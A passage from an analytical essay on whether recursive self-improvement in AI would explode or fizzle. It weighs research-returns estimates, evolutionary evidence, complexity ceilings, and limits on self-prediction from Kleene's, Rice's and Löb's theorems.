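The example is somewhat relevant to foresight, because Turing worked out what a general-purpose computer could do before anyone had built one. But it compares two people facing the same task, whereas a self-improver's successor is a better designer with a harder task. The comparison therefore provides a little evidence about b, the rate at which accuracy rises with skill, and none about a, the rate at which it falls with complexity.

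### More researchers instead of better ones

The best reply to Thorstad is a comment on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses his paper. The commenter agrees that "intelligence" is too vague to support a tight argument, but says that the strongest arguments are about research output and its price. If AI research makes AI researchers cheaper quickly enough, total research effort can grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Progress then speeds up even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last.

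This is a good reply, and it is consistent with Thorstad's account. He argues that ideas get harder to find because of the problem being studied, whoever studies it. He measures this by what a fixed amount of research achieves, but the amount of research need not stay fixed.

But research effort and foresight are different things, as an exchange about Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *rebooting the singularity* (2025) illustrates. The paper defends the hypothesis that progress will be rapid once AI can contribute to AI research. In the discussion below the announcement, one of its authors imagines a machine that duplicates a talented researcher called Ava. He expects n copies to contribute roughly in proportion to their number, since they can retrain and have new ideas. A company that hires n more people, by contrast, has to accept less and less talented ones. A critic answers that a few copies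 would help, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would entrench all her blind spots.

Suppose each researcher proposes a change with a directional accuracy of 0.1, and the team averages the proposals. If the researchers' errors are independent, the averaged proposal of 100 researchers has an accuracy of about 0.71. If all 100 make the same error, it stays at 0.1. If half of the squared error is common to everyone, the accuracy can't exceed about 0.14, however many researchers there are. Copies of an AI can do more work and run more tests, but they add foresight only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

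### Human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But by his rough dates, *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years to evolve from *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* took only 1.8 million to evolve from *Homo erectus*.

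One objection is that these three points in the fossil record are arbitrary, and the later stage may have brought a smaller improvement. Yudkowsky answers that brain size grew at a steady or moderately increasing rate over the whole period. He adds that if each gain had been much harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up. But only one species has language and technology, whereas millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

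Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger, which would hide a rise in difficulty. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did, but thinks population genetics limits how much this can explain. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000, spreading takes about 875 generations. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if the benefit of each mutation had fallen steeply, evolution would nearly have stopped. He concedes that this argument has a gap, because fitness is not the same as intelligence. If individuals strongly preferred slightly cleverer mates, tiny gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in fitness.

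This evidence is more useful than the comparison with Turing for judging foresight. Evolution never acquires foresight, so its record shows how quickly improvement gets harder for a designer whose skill stays the same. If improvement hardly got harder, even slow growth in a self-improver's skill would be enough to keep up.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the evolutionary record. Yudkowsky himself says the human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. Human ancestors may therefore have become more intelligent without adding many features that had to fit together, so evolution would not have had to overcome the difficulty of improving more complex designs. The record may also be unrepresentative, because only a species whose ancestors kept improving could study the question. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this kind of selection effect in their commentary on Chalmers.

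To apply the result to AI, Yudkowsky argues that improvement should get harder more slowly for engineers than for natural selection. Evolution has very rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are of little use, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it. But engineers understand wheels. When a design has outgrown its designer's understanding, the comparison assumes the designer still has foresight, which is the point in question. A designer without foresight could still search blindly, but would match evolution only by running trials on a similar scale, with a whole population of variants in each of hundreds of thousands of generations.

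## Working out when rising difficulty stops the loop

The fossil record gives only a rough idea of how fast improvement gets harder. Another approach is to assume a rate and work out what happens to the loop.

Chalmers's halving series (gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) levels off only about 21% above its start because the gains shrink so fast. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the series levels off at 2.65 times its start. If each is 99% of the one before, it levels off at about 17,000 times. A series with no ceiling can grow much more slowly than the last two. If the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the gains add up without limit, but the system needs about 620 generations to double. How far a series gets in the first few dozen generations therefore matters more than whether it has a ceiling.

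### Logarithmic returns and chess

Yudkowsky describes a bleaker case, the "intelligence fizzle", as one of three possibilities, though his own view is close to the opposite one. In many computing tasks, steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work w into improving itself might then gain only log(w). If it put that gain back in, it would get log(w + log(w)), and so on. For w = 100, with natural logarithms, the results are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so putting the gain back in adds about 1% the first time and almost nothing after that.

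In this sequence the AI adds its gain to a fixed stock of work. If it keeps working instead, under the same logarithm its intelligence keeps growing forever but never explodes. The computer scientist Edward Felten considered that version in 2018 on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University. If a machine's intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is slightly faster than a straight line.

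Felten based his use of a logarithm on computer chess. For more than 30 years, the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns.

The argument treats Elo as the natural measure of skill, but Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, to Magnus Carlsen, who peaked at 2882. Komodo's rating is only 17% higher, but the gap implies that it would score 94% per game on average and win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

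The same problem affects a comparison in *Summary*, the post that condenses Thorstad's paper. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and the post says computers have not become 33 million times as intelligent. That may be true, but nobody has a scale of intelligence that could confirm it.

The useful scale for a self-improver measures how much faster a stronger system improves its successor. Chess ratings can't measure this, because the rated programs didn't design their successors.

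### Naam's ceilings

Naam's example, in which a team of level 1 builds an AI of level 2 and progress stalls at 4, assumes that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence. If it rises as the p-th power instead, and every designer puts in the same amount of work, a designer of level I can build a successor of level

2 × I^(1/p)

The levels stop rising where a designer can build only its own equal, which happens at level

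2^(p/(p−1))

| p | Level of the tenth AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 108 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 1,024 | none |

So the AIs' levels can converge without staying small. With p = 1.1, the tenth AI is already more than 100 times the original team's level, and Chalmers gave 100 times as an example of a threshold for AI++. The ceiling is below 100 times only if p is more than about 1.18.

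The ceiling also depends on the size of the first step. If the team could build an AI of only 1.1 times its own level, the square rule would give a ceiling of 1.1², or 1.21. This case is nearly the same as Chalmers's halving series. A tenfold first step would give a ceiling of 100.

Gwern's objection to Naam's original 70% figure is that an AI unable to design anything better could still copy itself. Naam's updated post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, no longer includes the figure. In that version, the first AI's successors gain 40%, then 19%, and the total gain is a doubling, which matches the ceiling of 4.

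Naam expects p to be well above 1, by analogy with computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet exact simulation was still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods needed four times as much computing for a system twice as large.

Gwern replies that results about computational difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in that sense. But programs have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 one had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape without simulating the physics, has largely solved protein folding, one of Naam's examples.

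These results also leave out constant factors. Better code and specialized chips can make a program run orders of magnitude faster without changing how its running time scales. In Naam's model, if every AI designer did ten times as much work per generation, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 40 for p = 2, and from 8 to 800 for p = 1.5.

Gwern's last reply is that a designer can add resources. Naam's ceilings are based on the same amount of work in every generation. If each generation does twice as much work as the last, the levels for p = 2 become 2, 4, 8 and 16, the same as if difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence. Adding resources helps only to the extent that extra work can make up for a lack of intelligence.

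Together these replies defeat the claim that complexity theory rules out an intelligence explosion. But they don't show that p is close to 1 for designing minds, and the reply about approximation depends on some foresight. Mathematicians can prove how close a travelling salesman's tour is to the best one, but a designer who settles for a rough answer about a successor may not know how wrong it is. Naam mentions this risk in passing, as "an important caveat for our AI trying to bootstrap itself".

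### The returns parameter

If the work doubles with every generation, it takes more workers. Once AIs do the research, better software can supply them by letting the same hardware run more AI researchers. Whether it supplies them fast enough depends on the returns parameter r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Eth and Davidson (2025) explain r with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organization Forethought. One AI writes one paper a month, and after 2 papers the hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the number of AIs in the model reaches infinity after 8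 months. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The times in the table are based on a first doubling of one month.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
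| 0.5 | twice as long | 13-fold improvement after a year |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 46-fold improvement after a year |
| 1 | the same | 4,096-fold improvement after a year |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | model reaches infinity after 9 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | model reaches infinity after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | model reaches infinity after 2.7 months |

A fizzle isn't necessarily slow. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the first year at r = 0.7 would resemble a year of AI progress at the 2025 pace, including the progress that came from more and better hardware.

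Nobody can measure r in a closed loop yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. Comparing the two gave a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (measured by data instead of computing) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems.

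The chess figure measures how much computing a program needs rather than its rating, so it avoids the argument over Elo. It puts chess slightly below the threshold, so Felten's example does point toward a fizzle. But the programs didn't use deep learning, so they may be weak evidence about systems that do.

The image-recognition figure leaves out improvements made after training and gains in capability, so Eth and Davidson allow up to a factor of two for each. With the other evidence, that gives a range for r of about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software-driven explosion under those conditions if people don't intervene. The adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold, so the estimate supports only the conclusion that r is not obviously far from 1.

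Intel is a poor test of what happens when a product can take over the research that improves it, though Naam offers the chipmaker as evidence that such loops don't explode. Tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores worked there on better processors, yet the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Davidson has estimated r for computing hardware at about 5 to 7, far above the threshold. The loop still didn't explode, because people did much of the work and better chips didn't produce more engineers.

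### Fixed hardware and experiments

The historical estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could run more and larger experiments each year, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from hardware. Eth and Davidson add that each new scale of hardware may have made new easy ideas available. With fixed hardware, those ideas would run out. Both effects would make r lower in a closed loop than in the historical estimates.

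More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if they do, the limited data available rule out a software-driven explosion.

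In a reply to Naam, the writer William Hertling gave the example of an AI that needs all its hardware for 12 hours to test one idea. Testing 1,000 ideas would take it 1.4 years, but if it could rule out 900 of them in advance, it would finish in 50 days. Foresight can therefore substitute for hardware, so any estimate of r under fixed hardware includes a guess about how good the AI's foresight will be.

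### Newer estimates

Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to using a single number. If research is one quantity, then some number of first-year computer science students must be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits r in two. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing on tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The returns are

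efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

where β is how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and λ is 1 if parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do. With each advance, efficiency rises at a rate η and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks at a rate μ. The last term, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another.

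An explosion requires efficiency returns and capability returns to both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI researchers wait for people to finish the tasks still left to humans, and if only capability improves, the same computing is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 (with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that sample from the uncertainty in these estimates. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

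This improves on using a single r because it allows for research tasks that extra copies of an AI can't do. Judging which ideas will work in a much more complex successor could be such a task. But the model assumes that the human share of tasks shrinks at a constant proportional rate, so it can't represent foresight that gets worse as designs become more complex. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require.

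*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides the loop differently, and one of its factors is how much extra research effort a gain in AI capabilities produces. The paper finds almost no evidence on this factor. To pass the threshold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to add about 15% to research effort. A rough calculation from the last two years suggests it currently adds less. This doesn't contradict an r above 1, because r describes a loop in which AIs do all the research, and people still do some of it today.

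Ord asks what follows if r exceeds 1. In the standard equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), where A is the efficiency of the software. Ord calls that exponent r. Forethought uses r for a different quantity, λ/β in this notation, but both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β.

In the equation, improvement is continuous, but each round of a real loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. Ord shows that A can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

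Eth and Davidson had discussed a version of this problem. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to keep falling like that. In one trajectory Ord considers plausible, growth speeds up until the loop runs about as fast as machines allow, continues exponentially at that pace, and then levels off. In that case, the last three rows of the table above describe only the early part of an explosion.

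Ord also warns that measuring returns over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. An r of 1.4 today would be evidence for an explosion, but r could fall below 1 after a few more doublings.

### Lost foresight or exhausted ideas

The returns parameter measures how much progress a given amount of research produces, but it doesn't show why that amount changes. *Why AI may not foom* represents each possible improvement by two numbers: u, the factor by which it multiplies performance, and d, the intellectual labor it takes. As the easy ideas run out, the remaining improvements have a smaller u or a larger d. If the designer loses foresight instead, good improvements are still available, but it can't tell which ones they are until it has done the work of trying them.

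Suppose a designer tries 100 ideas in one year, and 40 of them work. The next year it tries another 100 and makes half as much progress. It may be that 40 ideas work again but each is worth half as much, or that only 20 work, each worth as much as before, because the designer chose worse ideas to try. The estimate of r falls by the same amount in both cases. A better predictor would restore the lost progress if the designer chose worse, but might do nothing if each working idea was worth less.

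Historical estimates of research returns come from people who worked on ever more complex systems without becoming much more intelligent themselves. How well the estimates apply to a self-improving AI depends on why those returns diminished. If ideas were running out, an AI would face the same shortage. If the cause was partly that people could no longer predict what would work, an AI would do better than the record suggests if its foresight kept improving, and worse if its designs outgrew its foresight faster than happened with human researchers.

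Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers. Those reports would improve estimates of r but wouldn't separate the two causes, because a company might spend more on experiments in either case.

To tell whether good ideas are running out or foresight is failing, companies would need to record what the designer predicted before each experiment and also test a random sample of the ideas it rejected. If good ideas are running out, the chosen and rejected ideas should both get worse. If foresight is failing, the chosen ideas should get worse while the rejected ones get slightly better, until there is little difference between them. Companies could also compare how well older and newer AIs predict the results of the same past experiments, as long as none of the AIs had seen the results in training.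 The ideas would then stay the same while the designer changed. Asking one AI to predict experiments on both simple and complex systems would show how much foresight it loses as the systems become more complex.

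## What theorems about self-knowledge rule out, and what they allow

Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem don't show that a self-improver's foresight about its successors must eventually run out, so such records are still worth keeping. People often cite these results as support for the claim that no system can fully understand itself. That claim combines several different ones. One is false, and the others are true but mostly concern knowledge that is exact, complete or certain. A designer can usually manage with less.

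### A complete self-description

A system can contain a complete description of itself. The mistaken objection is that the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) makes a similar argument about memory. It argues that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves nowhere to record the result, and that any extra memory becomes part of the system that needs modeling.

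A finite text certainly can't contain an exact copy of itself with room to spare. But it can contain instructions for producing the whole text, as this one does:

> Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys ends up with the text they started from. There is no regress, because the quoted phrase does two jobs: the reader writes it once as an instruction and once as a quotation. Programs that print their own source code, known as quines, use the same trick. In Python, one fits on a single line:

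`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text between the single quotation marks is a template of the whole program, with a gap marked %r. The last command fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that covers much more than printing. Let f be any computable procedure that turns each program into another program. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a proof that comes down to four steps:

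1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own code, treats the output as a program, and runs that.
2. Let v be the program that takes any u and outputs f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v).
4. By step 1, e runs v on v's own code and then runs the output. By step 2, that output is f(d(v)), which is f(e). So e behaves as f(e) does.

With a suitable f, the program e can print its own code, count its instructions, simulate its first million steps or write an edited copy. This works for programs of any size, so growing complexity never prevents self-description. Yampolskiy's objection holds for a system that tries to keep a full record of its own memory at every moment. But a self-improver needs its code, and a program that takes up 1% of a machine's memory leaves plenty of room to store a description of itself and work on it.

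Having a complete copy of itself does very little for an AI's foresight. An AI could store all its parameters on disk and know no more about the effect of changing them than people know about the effect of editing their DNA, a comparison that Yampolskiy also makes. *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list post from 2008, uses DNA to argue the opposite: a brain can learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge and human genes contain only about 10⁷, so people have room to understand their own code. This shows only that they have the storage space. Foresight requires a self-model, a description from which a system can predict its own behavior or the effect of changing itself. A list of parameters is not a self-model until somebody can draw predictions from it.

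### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s, before anyone had written a quine, the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that builds copies of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, describes the design's three units. One builds any machine whose description it receives on a tape, a second copies tapes, and a third controls the other two. If the tape describes all three units, the controller has the second unit copy the tape and the first build a new machine from the description, then gives the new machine the copied tape. Like the quoted phrase, the tape is used in two ways. The building unit follows it as instructions, and the copying unit duplicates it without interpreting it.

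Von Neumann wanted to explain why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have produced more and more complex descendants. In lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he proposed that there is a minimum number of parts below which machines can build only simpler machines. Above that threshold, the process can, "if properly arranged, become explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself. By complexity he meant "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to ability than to the number of interlocking parts. He did not define complexity exactly or give a figure for the threshold.

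*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved a precise version. It gives each entity a "generation rank" and shows that offspring usually have a lower rank than their parents. Offspring avoid this decline only if the parent's rank reaches a certain threshold.

Copying alone doesn't produce more complex machines. The university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* stress that von Neumann considered self-copying trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the minimum complexity at which evolution could begin. Zhang and colleagues explain that his machine can carry an extra device, which the tape also describes. A random change to that part of the tape gives the offspring a different device, which its own offspring inherit. But a random change to the description of the three basic units usually leaves the offspring sterile.

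Von Neumann showed that machines can have descendants more complex than themselves, but in his scheme the improvements come from blind mutation. A lineage above his complexity threshold can keep improving without any foresight, but it faces the full effect described by Fisher's model, in which random changes are less likely to help as complexity grows.

### Predicting oneself

A theorem supports the claim that a system can't predict itself. Suppose a predictor takes any program and forecasts whether it will answer yes or no. By Kleene's theorem, a programmer can write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and gives the opposite of the forecast answer. The predictor is wrong about this program, whatever method it uses.

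The same argument shows that no general method can forecast all programs much faster than they run. Suppose the predictor needs only a million steps to forecast any program that runs for up to a billion. The contrarian program spends about a million steps running the predictor and a few more reversing its answer, so it finishes well within a billion steps and the forecast is wrong. A person or an AI faces a simple version of this problem when trying to answer truthfully, with yes or no, the question "Will you answer no to this question?"

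The theorem shows only that no single method can predict what every program will do, so Yampolskiy goes too far in concluding that an agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first. Anyone can tell in a moment that a program that counts to a billion and then prints "done" will print "done". The contrarian program makes the forecast wrong only because it reads the forecast before acting, and most successors would not read their designer's predictions in order to falsify them.

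Foresight also requires much less than an exact forecast. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in a paper whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015) from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), start from what they call the Vingean principle. An agent can reason about a smarter successor only in general terms, because predicting the successor's every action would require being just as smart. The usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that this gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* applies the same idea to a player's own mind. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what the thoughts will be, but expects them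 to help.

One can estimate that Komodo would score 94% against Magnus Carlsen without predicting any moves. A designer choosing between two changes needs this kind of estimate for each. OpenAI used much smaller models to make similar forecasts of some of GPT-4's properties, predicting average performance but not any single answer.

The theorem doesn't limit how good such estimates can become, or show that they must get worse as designs grow. Deep Blue's makers had an unusually good basis for their estimates because they had written the search procedure themselves. People who train a large neural network have a much weaker basis because they know little about how the network works, but no diagonal argument prevents them from learning more.

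### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

Instead of predicting what a successor will do, a designer might ask only whether it will be better. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits how generally that question can be answered. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Zhang and colleagues apply this to the property of performing above a given level and call the result the "incompleteness of foresight".

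To see why it holds, suppose a procedure could recognize every improvement. Take one program that is known to be an improvement, and any other program p. Write a new program that first runs p and, if p ever finishes, ignores its output and behaves like the improvement. The new program is an improvement if p finishes, but not if p runs forever, because then it never gets past running p. The procedure could therefore be used to tell whether any program will finish. But that is impossible, because we could write a program that applies this test to itself, then runs forever if the test says it will finish and stops if the test says it won't.

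Rice's theorem allows a test for a property of programs, such as being very intelligent, that is correct for many programs and gives no verdict on the rest. For example, a compiler can replace one instruction with a faster equivalent and be right every time. A designer who accepts only changes of this sort will miss some improvements but never accept a bad change. Yampolskiy therefore overstates the theorem when he writes that it makes it impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for such properties, though he adds that programs written for a specific goal avoid the problem.

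Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited running time. In practice, a successor has to produce answers before a deadline, and anyone can check whether it does so on a given task by running it until time is up. With a fixed list of tasks and a time limit, a tester can in principle answer every question about its score. But a program that reads just 100 yes-or-no inputs can receive about 10³⁰ combinations of them, which is too many to test, so testers have to rely on samples. A random sample of 1,000 tasks gives a program's success rate to within about 3 percentage points, whether the program is simple or complex. This method tests a finished successor, so it does not count as foresight.

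A related theorem is closer to the argument about complexity. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a program that correctly decides whether each program up to some length will finish. That length can't be much longer than the decider itself. Otherwise, a programmer could use the decider to build a slightly longer program that does the opposite of whatever the decider predicts about it, and the decider would be wrong about a program it is supposed to get right. So a program with complete knowledge of all programs of a given size must be about that size or larger.

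This resembles premise 3 of the original argument, that understanding good enough for one version gives less foresight about the next. But the theorem covers every program of a certain length, including those written to defeat the decider, whereas a self-improver chooses which changes to consider and needs only one good one at a time. Yudkowsky also notes that real programs come nowhere near the theorem's upper limit. He would be astonished if a Turing machine (a simple idealized computer) with 500 internal states could solve the problem for all machines with up to 50. Engineers have never had complete knowledge of this kind about programs of any interesting size, yet they improve software all the time.

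Rice's theorem rules out a sign accuracy of 100% over all possible changes. Bansal and colleagues measured a sign accuracy of 82% for Claude Opus 5.5 on ideas that might plausibly have worked. The theorem has no bearing on whether that figure will rise or fall as the systems under study become more complex.

Yampolskiy raises two practical difficulties that are separate from Rice's theorem. The first is that most changes help with some tasks and hurt others, so a designer has to decide whether a program that is better at chess and worse at poker is an improvement. The second is that nobody knows how to test intelligence above their own level. This second difficulty is smaller when a solution is easier to check than to find. Someone who can't factor a 300-digit number can still multiply a successor's proposed factors together to see if they are right. No similar check exists for a research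 plan that will take ten years to produce results.

### Acting only on proof

A very cautious self-improver might accept only changes that it can prove are good, rather than rely on samples. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system in *Gödel Machines* in 2003. The machine's software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the information it has about its environment, and its goal, expressed as a utility function. Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, that the software can describe itself without circularity for the same reason that quines can exist. A proof searcher works through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that running a particular program to rewrite the machine will increase utility. The machine then runs that program, which can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

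The machine has to prove that making this rewrite now is better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding something better later, so a proved rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) presents the machine as a new application of the self-reference trick Gödel used to show the limits of mathematics.

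The guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct, and it covers only rewrites whose benefit the machine can prove. It covers very little for language models, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that a change to a model's training will make it better at questions it hasn't seen. A Gödel machine without such axioms would keep searching and never change itself. Zhang and colleagues observe that practical systems no longer require proof, and even the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, relies on test scores.

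### The Löb obstacle

Even a machine with plenty of proofs available would have trouble trusting its successor. Suppose an agent acts only when a proof system T proves that the action will achieve its goal. The agent considers handing over to a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It can't foresee the successor's actions, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
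2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can confirm step 1 by reading the successor's code. For step 2, T would have to prove, for each possible action, "if T proves that this action achieves the goal, then the action achieves the goal". Löb's theorem (1955) states that T can prove a sentence of this form only if T can prove that the action achieves the goal. So the agent can approve only actions it could have justified without the successor.

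The proof relies on self-reference once more. Let S be the sentence "this action achieves the goal", and suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S". T can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves that T proves L. Combined with L, this gives a proof of S.
2. Since T trusts its own proofs of S, S is true.
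3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if T proves L, then S. But that is exactly what L means, so T has proved L.
4. T can check this proof of L too, and S follows.

These steps work for any sentence S, so a system that trusted itself on every sentence could prove every sentence, including false ones.

The agent could still trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a strong system can often prove that everything a weaker one proves is true. But that successor could only trust a successor whose system is weaker still. Each generation would have fewer axioms to reason with, which is a poor basis for self-improvement.

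Löb's theorem is a problem for agents that must prove a conclusion before acting on it. According to MIRI's summary, Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real-world agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They study such agents because proof is the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. The obstacle is the same for simple and complicated successors, so it gives no reason to expect foresight to decline from one generation to the next.

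Researchers have proposed several ways around it, each with drawbacks. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first doesn't have to endorse all its judgments in advance. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits, but then the protected parts would never improve.

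*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning instead. Löb's proof assumes that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything its logic can prove. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief make all three assumptions, and they become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like L. The paper offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency while keeping a plausible account of belief.

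Probability may offer a more natural way around these limits. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that adjusts its numerical estimates when it receives new arguments. If it learned that there is an argument for a quantity being large, it could raise its estimate without seeing the argument, which would be a useful form of self-trust. The paper describes this as plausible, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, but doesn't prove it. The estimator's conclusions would be provisional. For example, it could be confident that a set of axioms is consistent, then abandon that view if it learned of a contradiction.

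*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, also takes an approach that does not rely on proof. In its model, an agent's error in predicting its own future choices carries over into the final result without growing. According to the notes, this error must still shrink toward zero as the agent learns, or it could remain a permanent obstacle. They do not explain how the agent's foresight about itself would improve.

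Complete trust would cause its own problem, which Yampolskiy describes as the procrastination paradox. If a machine is sure that it will make a useful change later, it gains nothing by making the change now. It can reason the same way tomorrow, and so may never make the change.

### Mahoney's bound

Another claim is that no system can produce anything more complex than itself. If complexity means description length, this is nearly true. The Kolmogorov complexity of a program is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a program P₁ writes P₂, P₂ writes P₃ and so on, with no information from outside. Then P₁ and the number n are enough to specify Pₙ, because anyone can run P₁, run what it writes, and continue until they reach Pₙ. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, so Pₙ can be only about log₂ n bits more complex than P₁. That is about 10 bits after a thousand generations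 and 20 after a million.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved a bound of this order for self-improving programs. Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney defined a goal as a numerical score for a program's output and required each program to beat the previous one's score at some running time. Yampolskiy infers from the bound that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

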